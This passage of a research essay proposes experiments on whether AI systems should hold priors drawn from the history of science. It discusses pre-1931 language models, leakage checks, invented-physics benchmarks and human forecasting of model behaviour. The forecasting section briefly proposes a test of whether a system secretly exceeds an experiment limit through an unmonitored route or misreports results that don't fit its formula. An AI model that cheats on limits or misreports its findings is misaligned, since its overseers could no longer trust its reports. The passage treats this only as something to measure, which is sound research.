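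Finding a theory also takes more than a good prior, so researchers could test the prior separately. They could describe rival theories of gravity from 1912 to 1915, such as Gunnar Nordström's, which kept space-time flat, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. The descriptions would be in the style of the period and of similar length. If scientific prose passes on useful preferences, the model should favour general relativity by more than the length of its description would explain. Stanford's argument about unconceived theories suggests instead that the model would rank the theories sensibly once it had seen them but never propose general relativity itself. Someone who shares Sutton's view would expect little from any model that only reads, so a fair test would let the model request any measurement that was possible at the time.

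Several groups built suitable models in 2025 and 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published from 1700 to 1913. The History LLMs project, run by economic historians, made Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Ranke-4B's training data contains 80 billion tokens, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces similar models for Polish.

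The obvious confound is leakage, where text from after the cutoff gets into the training data. Luo and colleagues checked for it by asking models from five groups about 1,744 historical events. In the table, the lower figure counts only answers that give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The higher figure doesn't require the year.

| Model (version trained to answer questions) | Parameters (billions) | Cutoff | Events before cutoff recalled | Events after cutoff recalled |
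|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 | 1899 | 0.2–1.2% | 0.0–0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 | 1875 | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column shows that these models don't recall later events, but this is weak evidence that those events were absent from the training data. The column before it shows that the models also can't recall most of the events they were supposed to learn about.

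Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way library catalogues date journals and series. The catalogue date may be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a Victorian one. This is a problem for a test about physics because scientific journals can run for a century. The talkie model also has leaks about the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 base model was also trained on some text from after 1900, and this version starts from a cleaner base model.

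Another check measures surprisal, which is how improbable a text is under a model, for descriptions of events from each year. Levine and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both found that surprisal rises around the cutoff. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a model of classical Chinese, found a similar rise in other models of old text, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text. A rise may therefore show only that the later passages are less like the rest of the corpus.

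Teaching a model to answer questions can introduce modern ideas even if its original training text contained none. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers and acknowledge that this made talkie's behaviour anachronistic. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building every example answer from the words of a passage published before the cutoff and a short list of function words such as "the".

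*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a news report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes one of these models, Machina Mirabilis, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of its sources. Hla also gave it a big hint towards general relativity, the thought experiment about a lift that Einstein used while developing the theory.

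We can learn little from these failures about whether the scientific record makes a good prior, because the models are weak at science of any kind. On a set of difficult school science questions where guessing would score about 25 per cent, Luo and colleagues report 27.9 per cent for TypewriterLM and 35.6 per cent for talkie, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6 per cent. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text, although its books also contain some science. All the text is in English, but Einstein and Planck wrote mainly in German. Errors in scanning old pages also hinder training. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions made by people.

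Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation but with text from the web. The twin would be a useful control in a relativity test. If a model trained on text about relativity still can't reason with the theory, the old model's failure is probably due to its size. A success by the old model would be harder to interpret, since one page leaked into its training text might be enough to produce it.

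A cheaper option is to test ordinary models on research published after their training data end. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with a pool of 30 papers and reports that AI agents did worse on the newer ones. But companies rarely disclose exactly what a model was trained on, and newer papers may be harder for other reasons. The result also covers only agents available by June 2026.

### Worlds with different laws

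Researchers could test learners in newly invented simulated worlds, whose physics a model can't have memorized. They could build a large set of these worlds, some with laws that resemble ours and others with laws that don't, and match the two groups for description length. A learner would choose its own experiments, and its score would be the number of experiments it needed before it could predict new cases accurately.

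If the record-based view is right about how a prior calibrated to the record of human science works, a system with that prior should learn quickly in the familiar worlds and slowly in the strange ones. A system with a general simplicity measure should learn at about the same rate in both. The empiricist view predicts that a system with few built-in preferences will start slowly and overtake the others after practising on many worlds. People could take the same test, and if they made the same mistakes as the record-based system, that would support the claim that the system shares their prior.

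These experiments can measure how much a wrong prior slows a system down. They can't show which prior suits the real world, because the designer decides which prior will win on average by choosing the mix of worlds. This is another consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose the record-based system needs 20 experiments in a familiar world and 80 in a strange one, while the system using the general measure needs 35 in either. The record-based system then needs fewer experiments on average if fewer than a quarter of real problems are strange. The date split could help estimate that fraction, so the two tests are more useful together.

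Several benchmarks already have some of these features. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) starts with a room that follows ordinary physics and contains three movable balls and a grey tile that does nothing. Each of 14 other scenes changes one law. The ordinary room is an important control, because a system that has learned to expect changed laws might report one there too. *SciGame* (2026) likewise sets its discovery games in both the real world and a counterfactual one.

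In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), an agent places test particles in a world with an unusual force law, observes their noisy paths and revises its guess about the law. Part of its score depends on predicting the motion of particles it hasn't seen. *DiscoverPhysics* criticizes similar benchmarks for usually presenting familiar laws with altered parameters and telling the agent which variables matter. That would be a serious flaw in a test of priors, because an agent that knows the force depends on distance, and only has to find an unusual exponent, can rely on nearly everything it learned from human physics.

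An agent may also fail because its data don't contain the answer. If every ball in a world has the same mass, for instance, no experiment can show how force depends on mass. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) discusses this problem in connection with NewtonBench, which tests whether language models can rediscover laws across many physical settings. NewtonBench's designers argue that its laws can be identified from a rich enough sample, but a particular agent may not collect one. *LLM-IDEA* therefore keeps a single law fixed and switches between a way of observing that can identify it and one that provably can't. A failure counts against the agent's prior only when the agent's way of observing could have identified the law.

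Invented laws can also be too ordinary, as Yao and colleagues found with invented equations. A world whose laws are built from sines and powers isn't very strange, so some of the worlds should come from short random programs or from operations that have no name in physics.

### Having people forecast a system's behaviour

The safety argument is about predictability, so testing it requires a different experiment. Researchers would train two systems with the same design, data and computation, giving one a prior based on the track record of human science and the other a prior based on a general measure of simplicity. McCoy and Griffiths's distillation method could supply both priors, as long as the two biases lasted until the end of training.

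Participants would watch one of the systems extend 20 small data sets, without knowing which system it was. They would then see new data sets from the invented worlds, give their own answers, and estimate how likely the system was to choose each of several candidate formulas. Their own answers matter because of the main confound, which is that anyone who expects an accurate system to be right can easily forecast it, whether or not they understand how it generalizes.

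A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Participants forecast only whether the system will be right, and researchers score each forecast by its squared error. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who says "90 per cent" about every case has an average squared error of 0.09, while if it is right 60 per cent of the time, someone who always says "60 per cent" has an average of 0.24.

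| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 60% |
| Error from always stating that percentage | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Participants' error | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Share of the error removed | 11% | 33% |

System A is easier to predict in practice, which is what somebody deciding whether to rely on it would care about most. But participants had more insight into system B, since they could tell much better which cases it would get wrong. Christiano's hope that people could foresee how a system will generalize concerns the bottom row.

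The researchers would need to score conduct separately from predictability, because a system that predictably cheats would do well on predictability and badly on conduct, and an average would hide both results. To measure conduct, they could give each system a limit on the number of experiments and an unmonitored way to exceed it, then record whether it cheats and whether it reports results that don't fit its formula. Participants could also forecast these behaviors.

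The view that AI should share human priors predicts that participants will remove more of the error for the record-based system, especially on unfamiliar cases. If people can learn a strange system's habits just as well after watching it for an hour, this advantage should disappear with practice, and much of the argument for shared priors would fail. Conduct should differ only if the prior comes from scientists' prose, so the experiment would be worth repeating with two language models trained on equal amounts of text, only one of which includes scientific papers. Participants' backgrounds could also confound the result. Physicists may find a record-based system easy to forecast because they know the record, while people with no scientific training may find both systems equally odd.

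The closest existing evidence is the study by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, but its eight language models differed in size, training and ability, so the results can't isolate the effect of a prior. Talkie and its modern counterpart are more closely matched, although the difference between them is the age of their training text.

### Mixing priors

Nobody has to choose a single prior. A designer can give weight 1 − w to the record-based prior and weight w to a general measure:

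P(f) = (1 − w) × P_record(f) + w × P_general(f)

With w = 0.1, this mixture scores at most 0.15 bits per law worse than the record-based prior and at most 3.3 bits per law worse than the general measure. The loss on an ordinary law is barely noticeable, and on Planck's law in the invented example the mixture would give a probability of 0.017 instead of 0.01.

Researchers can use the date split to set the weight, w. In that example the best value of w is about 0.57, which gives the three laws a combined probability of 0.0031, compared with 0.0024 for the general measure alone and 0.0012 for the record alone. The mixture does better because the general measure and the record each give a low probability to at least one of the laws. Three laws are too few to set a reliable weight, so researchers would fit w to laws from one period and check it on laws from a later one. They could also count breakthroughs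 more heavily than routine laws, which would presumably raise w. How much more heavily depends on what people want from science, which a test can't determine.

Giving a hypothesis a small probability doesn't help if the system never tests it. This is the argument for running systems with different priors side by side, each with its own share of the experiments. But this can be wasteful. With the earlier figures, if a record-based system and a general one take turns and don't share results, the record-based system finishes its 20 experiments in a familiar world after about 40 in total. In a strange world, the general system finishes its 35 after about 70. The general system alone would have taken 35 in either world.

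The arrangement makes sense only if the systems share their data. In the best case, where each learns as much from the other's experiments as from its own, one of them has the answer after 20 experiments in a familiar world and 35 in a strange one. It would then take a few more experiments, chosen where the systems disagree, to settle which one was right. In practice, each system would choose some experiments that taught the other very little, and tests in the invented worlds could measure how many experiments this wastes.

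Separate systems also have a safety advantage. If the forecasting experiment found that a mixture with w = 0.1 was as easy to predict as a purely record-based system, there would be little reason to keep them separate. If even a small w made behaviour much harder to predict, developers could let a predictable system run the laboratory and restrict the other to suggesting hypotheses. They could not let the predictable system choose which suggestions to test, because it would assign a low probability to every unfamiliar hypothesis and so reject the ones the other system was meant to supply.
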